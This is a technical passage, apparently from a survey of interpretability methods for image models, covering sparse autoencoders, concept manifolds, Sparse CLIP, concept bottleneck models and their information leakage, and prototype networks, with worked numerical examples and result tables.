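ACE, ICE and CRAFT normally run separately for each class. Images of one class share many parts, so 10 or 25 directions can describe much of what they have in common. With 25 concepts per class, a thousand classes would need up to 25,000 directions, but ResNet-50's last layer has only 2,048 units.

NMF alone doesn't help find concepts once it can use as many directions as there are units, because it can then make each unit its own direction and rebuild every activation perfectly. This satisfies the non-negativity constraint but finds no concepts beyond the units themselves. A dictionary for all classes therefore needs another constraint, such as a limit on how many concepts each patch can use.

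Using a separate dictionary for each class makes classes hard to compare. NMF may find stripes for both zebras and tigers, but as two different directions, with no link to show they are the same concept. Separate runs also take time, and Zhang and colleagues needed about 1,000 hours of computing for their tests on ImageNet and birds.

### Why plain NMF fails on vision transformers

NMF needs non-negative activations. Many convolutional networks guarantee this with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. A vision transformer's patch vectors normally contain negative numbers, which sums of non-negative numbers cannot reproduce. The closest NMF can get to (2, −3, 1) is (2, 0, 1), which loses the entry with the largest magnitude. Setting negative values to zero beforehand would let NMF run, but the explanation would then describe different activations from the ones the transformer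 produced.

Allowing negative numbers in the directions would fix the arithmetic, but not the problem of locating concepts. Akash and colleagues applied their method to the patch vectors of the transformer ViT-B/16, just before its final block. The transformer kept 98% of its predictions when they replaced these vectors with the method's approximations, but the deletion score was only 0.02. They attribute the low score partly to the class token, which they left unchanged and which the transformer uses to make its prediction. This token already contains information from the patches by then, so removing concepts from the patches has little effect. For the same reason, the 98% is weak evidence that the concepts captured what the transformer uses.

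The maps were also diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. Self-attention mixes information from all patches, so the vector at one position may not describe what is visible there. Maps for colours and textures were better, and the one for "yellow peel" marked the banana.

ConEx can learn CAVs for transformers by averaging the patch vectors inside a segment, but it draws concept heatmaps only for convolutional networks. The choice of layer matters more for transformers. In ViT-B, the similarity between CAVs and new segments was 0.54 in the middle layer and 0.40 in the last, while in ResNet-50 it stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 across the three layers tested.

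## What do sparse autoencoders find in vision models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which supplied the visual words in BM25-V, describe each activation vector with a few directions from one large learned dictionary. In image models, SAEs have found directions for crashes, Brazil and the shadows of dogs. But two training runs on the same data can produce very different dictionaries.

An SAE solves the same equation as k-means and NMF, A ≈ UVᵀ, but allows only a few of a patch's concept strengths to be above zero. This limit lets a single dictionary serve all classes. The strengths can't be negative, but the concept directions can contain negative numbers, so the method works on vision transformers.

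### More concepts than units

The design of sparse autoencoders is based on two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic summarise in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of a language model. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

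Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, combine the two in one formula:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is an activation vector with *p* numbers, each dₖ is a direction of length 1, and zₖ is its strength. The formula comes with three assumptions: there are many more directions than dimensions (*m* is much larger than *p*), any two directions are nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity is close to zero), and only a few of the *m* strengths are non-zero for any one vector.

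The earlier two-unit layer shows why the last two assumptions matter. A wheel produced activations of (4, 0), grass (0, 4) and stripes (3, 3), so two units held three concepts. But a patch with both a wheel and grass could produce (4, 4), which has the same direction as stripes. Such confusions are rarer when few concepts occur together and their directions barely overlap. Larger layers have room for many more directions that barely overlap. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative.

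Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can meet all three conditions without containing anything people recognise. The conditions concern geometry, so only a separate test can show whether a direction represents a concept such as stripes.

### Encoding and decoding a patch

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form:

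z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. As in SpLiCE, the loss balances the reconstruction error against the sum of the activations. Training adjusts the SAE's weights and constants but not the image model.

Suppose an SAE for the two-unit layer has a b_dec of zero and three latents, with the directions (1, 0) for wheels, (0, 1) for grass and (0.71, 0.71) for stripes. The table shows the encoder's weights and the activations it computes for three patches.

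| Latent | Encoder weights | Constant | Stripes (3, 3) | Wheel (4, 0) | Grass (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Grass | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stripes | (2.12, 2.12) | −8.48 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |

For the striped patch, the stripes latent computes 2.12 × 3 + 2.12 × 3 − 8.48 = 4.24, and the other two output zero. The decoder multiplies 4.24 by (0.71, 0.71), which gives (3, 3) again. For the grass patch, the wheel latent's weighted sum is −4, which ReLU replaces with zero.

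Training favours this solution because of the penalty. Activations of 3 for "wheel" and 3 for "grass" would also rebuild the striped patch exactly, but they add up to 6 instead of 4.24. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the stripes activation, an effect known as shrinkage. With λ = 1, lowering that activation from 4.24 to 3.74 adds 0.25 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.5.

### Other ways of forcing sparsity

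Later variants replace the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, or add further requirements.

| Variant | What keeps the code sparse |
|---|---|
| L1 | A penalty on the sum of the activations |
| JumpReLU | A positive threshold, below which activations become zero |
| TopK | A limit of *k* active latents per vector |
| BatchTopK | A limit of *k* active latents per vector on average over a batch |
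| Matryoshka | One of the limits above, with nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the vector |
| Matching pursuit | A search that adds one direction at a time and stops after a few steps |

TopK avoids shrinkage because it needs no penalty, but it gives every vector the same number of latents. Suppose *k* = 2, a plain patch has activations of 5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a busy one has 4, 3 and 2. TopK keeps 5 and 0.4 for the plain patch, and 4 and 3 for the busy one. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six, so the plain patch gets one latent and the busy patch gets three. Both methods still require someone to choose *k*. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a function that computes a threshold for each vector from its scores.

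A Matryoshka SAE might have to reconstruct a vector from its first 1,000 latents alone, then from its first 4,000, then from all of them. The early latents therefore have to cover broad concepts, and the later ones can add detail. Matching pursuit finds the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. In the example above, the striped patch has dot products of 3, 3 and 4.24 with the three directions. The search picks stripes, which has the largest dot product, and can then stop because there is no remainder.

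Penalties can still help TopK. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) penalised the activations of latents that missed the top *k*. Across three image models and two datasets, the images that activated the same latent became more alike, while reconstruction quality stayed about the same.

### Whole images or patches

An SAE can learn from one vector per image or one per patch. Whole-image vectors, such as the class token, are closer to the model's output, but a latent learned from them doesn't show which part of the image activated it. Patch vectors show where in the image each latent is active, and they give the SAE far more training data. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) obtained more than 250 million patch vectors from ImageNet, 196 for each image.

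Patches also make it easier to separate things that occur in the same photograph, such as zebras and grass, although self-attention mixes some information between patches. Chiaburu and colleagues describe a whole image with patch latents by taking each latent's largest activation over the patches.

### Brazil, crashes and blue feathers

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on patch vectors from a late layer of CLIP and DINOv2. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of units in the layer. They then looked at the images that most strongly activated individual latents.

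One CLIP latent responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. The closest DINOv2 latents did not match these concepts. One responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest responses in ImageNet were to lamps.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that learning from text gives CLIP abstract and cultural concepts that purely visual training does not. This is plausible, since captions use the same word for a photograph and a cartoon of a crash. But the researchers found the latents by hand, and the absence of a latent from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

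They also tested latents by editing them. To change latent *k* from zₖ to z′ₖ, they decode the altered code and add back the original reconstruction error. The result is the same as moving the activation vector along one direction:

x′ = x + (z′ₖ − zₖ)dₖ

The rest of the model then computes a new answer from x′. This test measures the effect of a real change, whereas TCAV only estimates the effect of a tiny step along a direction.

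Reducing a latent for blue feathers made CLIP classify a photograph of a blue jay as a Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another test, a linear classifier labelled each patch of a beach scene using DINOv2's vectors. Suppressing a "sand" latent changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. These hand-picked examples show that editing a latent can have the effect its label suggests, but not how often it does.

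### Dictionaries that change between runs

Fel and colleagues trained the same type of SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. To compare two dictionaries, they paired their directions one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, and used that average as the score. Identical dictionaries score 1. The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 directions. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the directions, and convex NMF builds its directions from averages of real activation vectors.

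| Method | Variance explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

In one run, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good match in another run, where the closest direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that an average score of 0.5 means half the concepts reappear and the other half are new. But the average could also be 0.5 if every direction in the dictionary had shifted partially.

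Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, restricts where the directions can point:

D = WC

The rows of D are the directions, and C holds 32,000 cluster centres that k-means found among the activation vectors. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every direction is a weighted average of cluster centres, which would have been called visual words in the 2000s. The relaxed version in the table adds a small correction to each direction, which improves the reconstruction.

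Restricting the directions makes runs more alike, but the latents may still not match the objects in the images. To test this, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems of different types, and checked whether each type had its own latent. On DINOv2's activations, the restricted dictionary's best latent for a type correctly indicated in 95% of cases whether that type was present, compared with 81% for TopK. A latent that was always zero would have been right in 56 to 80% of cases, depending on the number of types, so TopK had learned little about some types.

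On natural images, the relaxed archetypal SAE found a DINOv2 latent for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that responded to barbers but not to their customers.

### One dictionary for three models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that several models share. It trains one set of 6,144 latents on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on class labels, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Each training step encodes one model's activations and uses the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of all three. A latent for "dog face" therefore has to help reconstruct all three models' activations.

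More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in the three models. Among the roughly 100 that contributed most to the reconstructions, 50 to 80% of the activations in one model coincided with activations in both of the others. These included latents for colours, thin wiry objects, bolts and dog faces. The most important latents were also the most widely shared, partly because a latent that helps all three models reduces the training loss more.

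Some latents were active almost only in DINOv2, including ones for lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted views and the corners of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues connect these to DINOv2's training, which compares different crops of the same picture.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23 to 38% of the shared directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ a lot, so some of the mismatch probably comes from instability.

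### When concepts form during training

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (August 2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues used SAEs to follow a vision transformer as it learned. They trained a separate SAE on the class tokens from each layer at each saved stage of training. To check whether a latent also appeared elsewhere, they ran the same images through the model and compared how the images ranked by activation. They did this in two ways, by applying the original SAE to the other layer and by finding the best match in that layer's own SAE, and kept the higher score.

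Early in training, the layer where a latent was easiest to detect often changed, more often to an earlier layer than to a later one. The later layers stabilized first and changed less afterwards. The size of the training set had little effect on most of these measurements. A high score shows that two latents rank images similarly, so such a change could also mean that another layer learned a different feature that tends to occur in the same images.

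### Turning a latent back into a picture

Two latents can respond to the same patches for different reasons. On a spotted bird, for instance, one may depend on whether there are spots and the other on how dense they are. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes such latents by editing one and using a separate decoder to turn the edited patch vectors into an image. If the spots become denser as the activation increases, the latent probably represents density.

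For a whole-image latent, the method uses gradients to find the patch latents that influence it most. It then changes the patch vectors along a combination of those latents' directions. This also shows which simple patterns support a more general concept.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the edited images help explain a latent. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about each of 1,000 latents and asked it which of two new photographs would activate the latent more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the results for DINOv3.

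| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activations | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High activations and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activations | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited images helped with birds but made the predictions slightly worse on ImageNet, and they are only as reliable as the decoder that generates them. Adding ordinary photographs with low activations helped more on both birds and ImageNet, and these photographs are much easier to obtain.

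### Splitting, absorption and dead latents

Feature splitting occurs when several latents divide up what a person would consider one concept. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on a network that recognises families of aircraft. One latent responded mainly to the cabin windows of business jets and another to those of airliners. This distinction helps identify aircraft, but anyone who wants to know whether the network uses windows has to find both latents. Other latents were polysemantic, such as one that responded mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, always on the Boeing 737.

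Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a latent for a general concept stays at zero on some examples because a more specific latent already represents that concept. Suppose "wheel" and "bicycle" have directions at right angles, and a patch showing a bicycle wheel contains each with strength 1. Two separate latents would add 2 to the L1 penalty, while a single "bicycle wheel" latent pointing halfway between the two directions would add 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary in which the "wheel" latent responds to the wheels of cars and carts but not those of bicycles.

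A person who looked at that latent's top images would call it "wheel" and miss the exception. TopK creates the same incentive, because the combined latent takes up one of the k active slots instead of two. A Matryoshka SAE can counteract this incentive. If "wheel" is in the first part of the dictionary and "bicycle wheel" is in a later part, the "wheel" latent must still respond to bicycles when the first part is used alone.

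Dead latents never activate, so they take up dictionary space without representing anything. In TopK, a latent that never reaches the top *k* receives no signal from the reconstruction error that could revive it. Many SAEs therefore add a second loss that trains unused latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With this loss and *k* = 32, Jacquier and colleagues counted 177 dead latents out of 8,192 for SigLIP2 on ImageNet, 22 for CLIP and none for a transformer trained on class labels.

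Larger dictionaries can have many more dead latents. In Templeton and colleagues' language model SAEs, the share rose from about 2% with 1 million latents to 65% with 34 million.

### Concepts that form a curve

Some visual properties vary continuously, and one direction can't represent the variation. For example, a curved edge can face any way, so the activation vectors for curved edges might form a circle. Researchers call such a curved set of vectors a concept manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe several ways in which an SAE can represent one:

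- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the plane containing the circle, and the same group is used for every curve.
- In tiling, each latent covers part of the circle, such as curves that open upwards.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents share the circle, and no small group accounts for it.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE variants on a language model, using concepts such as years and days of the week, and found mostly dilution. If image models behave similarly, someone who inspects latents one at a time will see a latent for "curves that open upwards" and miss the continuous property it belongs to.

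Manifolds may also explain some of the instability between runs. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point on a circle using non-negative strengths. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives an equally good set, but each latent's closest counterpart then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Two runs can therefore learn dictionaries that cover the same plane with no directions in common.

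*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions. Its simplest version keeps the *k* blocks with the longest vectors of strengths and allows any mixture of directions within a block. A vector's length shows how strongly a concept is present, and its position within the block shows which form the concept takes. On artificial data with known manifolds, the matching blocks recovered 93 to 97% of each concept's variance, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%.

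In InceptionV1, the method showed that a well-known group of units that detect curves at different angles all draw on one continuous manifold. In DINOv3, it found manifolds for shadows and lighting. An ordinary SAE had one latent for a rabbit's face, but a block placed the nose and eyes at different positions within the same concept. Most concepts had two to four dimensions. The disadvantage is that people must interpret a small map for each concept instead of a single number.

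### Building sparsity into CLIP

An SAE explains a model after it has been trained, and its reconstruction always loses some of the original activation. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, January 2026) instead trained CLIP to produce sparse vectors itself. The only two changes were applying ReLU to the final image and text vectors and making those vectors 72 times as long, at 55,296 numbers.

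CLIP's training already pushes images away from texts that don't match them, so sparsity doesn't require a separate penalty. Two vectors without negative numbers can be at right angles only if no coordinate is above zero in both, so unrelated images and texts must use different coordinates. After training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, fewer than 1% of the coordinates were active for a given input. In smaller experiments, L1 and TopK forced sparsity from the start of training and gave lower accuracy than ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually.

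| Test | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Average over ImageNet and five related collections | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Average over six collections of similar classes, such as car models | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Finding the image that matches a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the caption that matches an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

Sparsity therefore barely reduced accuracy in classification, but it did reduce accuracy in retrieval. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the sparse model concentrates on the main object, while captions often mention several objects.

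For comparison, replacing a smaller CLIP model's vectors with an SAE's reconstructions lowered its average on the first six collections from 57.5% to 56.6%. Images that activated the same Sparse CLIP coordinate were also more alike than images that activated the same SAE latent, with average cosine similarities of 0.55 and 0.52, respectively. Both are modest improvements over the 0.49 for random ImageNet images, and the SAE belonged to a different CLIP model.

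Sparse CLIP's coordinates work for both images and text, which makes them easier to name than latents learned from images alone. But training such a model from scratch doesn't explain a CLIP model that is already in use, because the two may rely on different concepts.

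## Can a model be built to decide through named concepts?

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) how to turn almost any network into a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and computes its answer only from them. They resize a layer to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to predict its concept and the whole network to give the right answer. Systems for recognising faces and animals had already worked this way in 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy.

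### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model scores "stripes" and "hooves" between 0 and 1 and then computes

zebra score = 4 × stripes + hooves − 2

horse score = hooves

For a zebra in deep shade, the model predicts 0.1 for stripes and 0.9 for hooves. The zebra score is −0.7 and the horse score is 0.9, so the answer is "horse". A user who can see the stripes replaces 0.1 with 1. The zebra score rises to 2.9 and the answer changes to "zebra", without retraining.

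Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts of the model, the concept predictor and the classifier that computes the answer:

- In independent training, the classifier learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the classifier then learns from its predictions.
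- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

With λ = 0, joint training produces an ordinary network whose units need not match any concept. A very large λ makes joint training resemble sequential training.

They tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. The table's last column gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical error in the grade.

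| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

For the ordinary network, the attribute errors come from linear classifiers trained on its activations afterwards. The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knees, and it made the concepts much easier to read out.

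To simulate a doctor's help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted signs with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two signs reduced the error in knee grades from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten signs were correct, because its classifier had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, inserting the true signs made the grades slightly worse. The bird results are optimistic because they assume that people never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

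The bottleneck also reduced errors when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images for that attribute had many different backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting it.

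### How concept scores give away the answer

Leakage occurs when concept scores contain information that helps predict the answer but isn't about the named concepts. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens using only "black wings" and "black bill". Both birds have both, so the true labels are (1, 1) for every image, and a classifier that received only these labels could do no better than guess. But the predicted score for "black wings" might be 0.97 for crows and 0.93 for ravens, perhaps because the raven's shape affects it slightly. The classifier can then learn

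raven score − crow score = 100 × (0.95 − black wings)

The difference is 2 for a raven and −2 for a crow, which softmax turns into 88% confidence in the right bird. Concept accuracy is perfect, since every score is far above 0.5. Yet a reader can't tell from "black wings: 0.93" why the bird is a raven. Correcting the score to its true value of 1 changes the difference to −5, so the model classifies every raven as a crow.

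Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced this effect with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, which made the concept labels useless for the task, but a classifier given the concept scores was still right 69% of the time. They had trained the concept predictor separately, so its training did not reward encoding whether a digit was odd. This information leaks because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance varies with the digit's general shape.

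A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another test, the answer depended on three unrelated yes-or-no properties, but the model had units for only two. After joint training, it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a network given the true values of the two properties, because both units had also encoded information about the third property. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to represent the missing property, but the unit didn't reliably learn it.

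In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models on the knee X-rays with a single concept each. Depending on the concept, its true value alone predicted the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single concept value must have contained much more information than the concept itself. The errors of independent and sequential models were much closer to those obtained from the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heatmaps for the bird concepts. Even with independent training, the heatmap for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that existing heatmap methods may not suit bottleneck models, so the heatmaps are weaker evidence than the single-concept test.

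### Stopping leakage, or living with it

The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the classifier receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should, on artificial tasks where the concepts carried no information about the answer. In the bird example, the model would have to guess between crows and ravens. But rounding treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, which hides the model's uncertainty. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about the digits.

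Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to having too few concepts and a concept predictor that is too simple. They predict concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones, and add a side channel for information that the concepts lack. The side channel improves accuracy, but the answer no longer depends only on the named concepts.

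*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

Such side channels can make correction useless, since the classifier may not use the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by adding a training term for the error in the answer after all named concepts are set to their true values. This trains the classifier to use the named concepts, while the other units supply what is missing. Correcting concepts then improved the answers. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models.

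This shows that a leaky model can remain correctable. The explanation is still incomplete, because 500 small weights can add up to a large contribution, and the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that they do. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is useful and that a model without leakage can't explain the missing part either. This defence is reasonable if users know the explanation is partial, but a list of concept scores doesn't show how much it leaves out.

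### Bottlenecks without concept labels

The original method needs concept labels for the training images. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids this by starting from a finished network, which it leaves unchanged. It adds a projection, which turns activations into concept scores, and a new classifier that uses only those scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe several ways to learn the projection:

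- The original post-hoc version learns concept directions from a separate labelled collection, such as Broden, much as TCAV does. If the network is CLIP, the text vector of a word can serve as the direction.
- The label-free version takes a list of concepts from a language model such as GPT-3. CLIP scores how well each training image matches each phrase, and the projection learns to reproduce these scores.
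- VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, to decide whether each concept is present in an image.

These bottlenecks can be quite accurate, but accuracy is a poor measure of their concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained a classifier on the resulting scores. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions.

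A layer with two units, A and B, shows why. Take two arbitrary directions and give them names:

"wheel" = A + 2B

"grass" = 3A − B

Adding the first score to twice the second gives 7A, and subtracting the second from three times the first gives 7B. A classifier can therefore recover both activations and compute whatever the original network computed. If the zebra logit was 7A, the new model computes it correctly, but its explanation is nonsense because it has zebras depending on "wheel" with a weight of 1 and "grass" with a weight of 2.

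Larger layers work the same way, and if the activations vary in only a few directions, fewer random scores than units are enough. The arithmetic doesn't depend on where the directions come from, so CLIP's text vectors for randomly chosen words would also work if they pointed in enough different directions.

### Testing the concepts separately

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested the concept scores themselves, using artificial pictures of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. For each bottleneck, they compared a classifier trained on its scores with a fixed classifier that applies the correct rule, such as "red, striped and square". Unlike the fixed classifier, the trained one can compensate for wrong concept scores. Guessing would be correct about 3% of the time.

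| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Correct fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP's scores | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Scores from DINOv3 with text vectors | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

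Every trained classifier was almost perfect, including the one trained on Grounding DINO's concepts, even though the correct rule was barely more accurate than guessing when applied to those concepts. Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training. Consistent errors do not cancel out, so if a labelling model assigns the label "boat" whenever it detects water, the bottleneck learns to label water as "boat".

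The other source of error is a difference between the concept images and the task images. Stripes learned from abstract patterns may produce different activations from stripes on a small square. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk, without needing concept labels for the task, by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily the classifier separated them, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

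Their measure of labelling errors looks less reliable. It computes how strongly the errors correlate with the network's activations, and it ranked Grounding DINO slightly ahead of CLIP and DINOv3, although Grounding DINO's concepts did worst under the fixed rule. The pictures show simple shapes on white backgrounds, very unlike the photographs these models learned from, so the models may label concepts better on ordinary photographs.

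### Choosing words that rebuild the image vector

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) presents PCBM-ReD, which chooses its concepts from what the network already encodes. A sparse autoencoder first finds directions in CLIP's image vectors. A multimodal language model describes the images that most strongly activate each direction. Another language model condenses the descriptions into short phrases and rates them from 1 to 10, favouring phrases that name something visible, help to separate the classes and don't describe the background. A program then selects from the highest-rated phrases, each time adding the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors.

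For a new image, PCBM-ReD approximates the image vector as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors, as SpLiCE does. It then discards whatever the phrases can't reconstruct and classifies the sum:

class score = Σⱼ wⱼ (cⱼ · v) + b

Here wⱼ is the amount of phrase *j* in the image, cⱼ is its text vector, *v* holds the class weights and *b* is a constant. Each phrase's contribution to the score can therefore be calculated exactly. The table compares this bottleneck's accuracy with that of others on the same version of CLIP.

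| Model | CIFAR-100 | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Original post-hoc bottleneck | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| PCBM-ReD | 70.0% | 72.0% |

With a larger CLIP model, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 collections, compared with 87.4% for the linear classifier. The gap was wider on skin lesions (81.4% against 83.2%), which Gong and colleagues link to general language models' difficulty with medical terms. On the three collections where they varied the number of phrases, about 300 were enough for nearly full accuracy.

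Phrases chosen to rebuild the image vector should give high accuracy, and the random directions show that high accuracy is not evidence that the phrases are meaningful. Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations for visibility, accuracy and a causal link to the class. PCBM-ReD scored higher than a version that took its concepts from a language model without looking at images. Still, a phrase can be accurate and explain little. For example, one of the flower concepts, "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", includes the scientific name for passion flowers.

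### This part looks like that part

Some visual evidence is easier to show than to name. ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019, learns a set of prototypes, each of which is the activation vector of a patch from a training image. As Xiao, Ding and Liu (2022), in *Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition*, describe it, the network compares each prototype with every position in a new image and keeps the highest similarity:

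class score = Σⱼ wⱼ maxₚ s(zₚ, vⱼ)

Here zₚ is the activation vector at position *p*, vⱼ is a prototype, and the similarity *s* increases as the two vectors get closer. During training, the program repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images, so each prototype can be displayed as a real image part. An explanation can show a wing in the new photograph next to the training wing it resembles. BagNet also adds up evidence from patches, but it has no stored examples to compare them with.

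ProtoPNet pushes each prototype to belong to one class. Xiao and colleagues remove this requirement, so that several dog breeds can share a prototype for floppy ears, and they call the shared prototypes visual words. They also train the combined heatmap of an image's ten most similar words to match the Grad-CAM heatmap of an ordinary ResNet-34. On 120 dog breeds, their model reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for ProtoPNet and 79.0% for the ordinary network. Their model beat ProtoPNet on all six image collections and beat the ordinary network on one.

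Xiao and colleagues measure interpretability by how much the two heatmaps overlap. Their model scored 0.65 to 0.81, and ProtoPNet scored 0.22 to 0.43. Each heatmap keeps half of the pixels, so two unrelated heatmaps would score about 0.33, and ProtoPNet's scores were close to that. But their model was trained to produce this overlap, and a match in location doesn't show that the visual words mean anything to a person.

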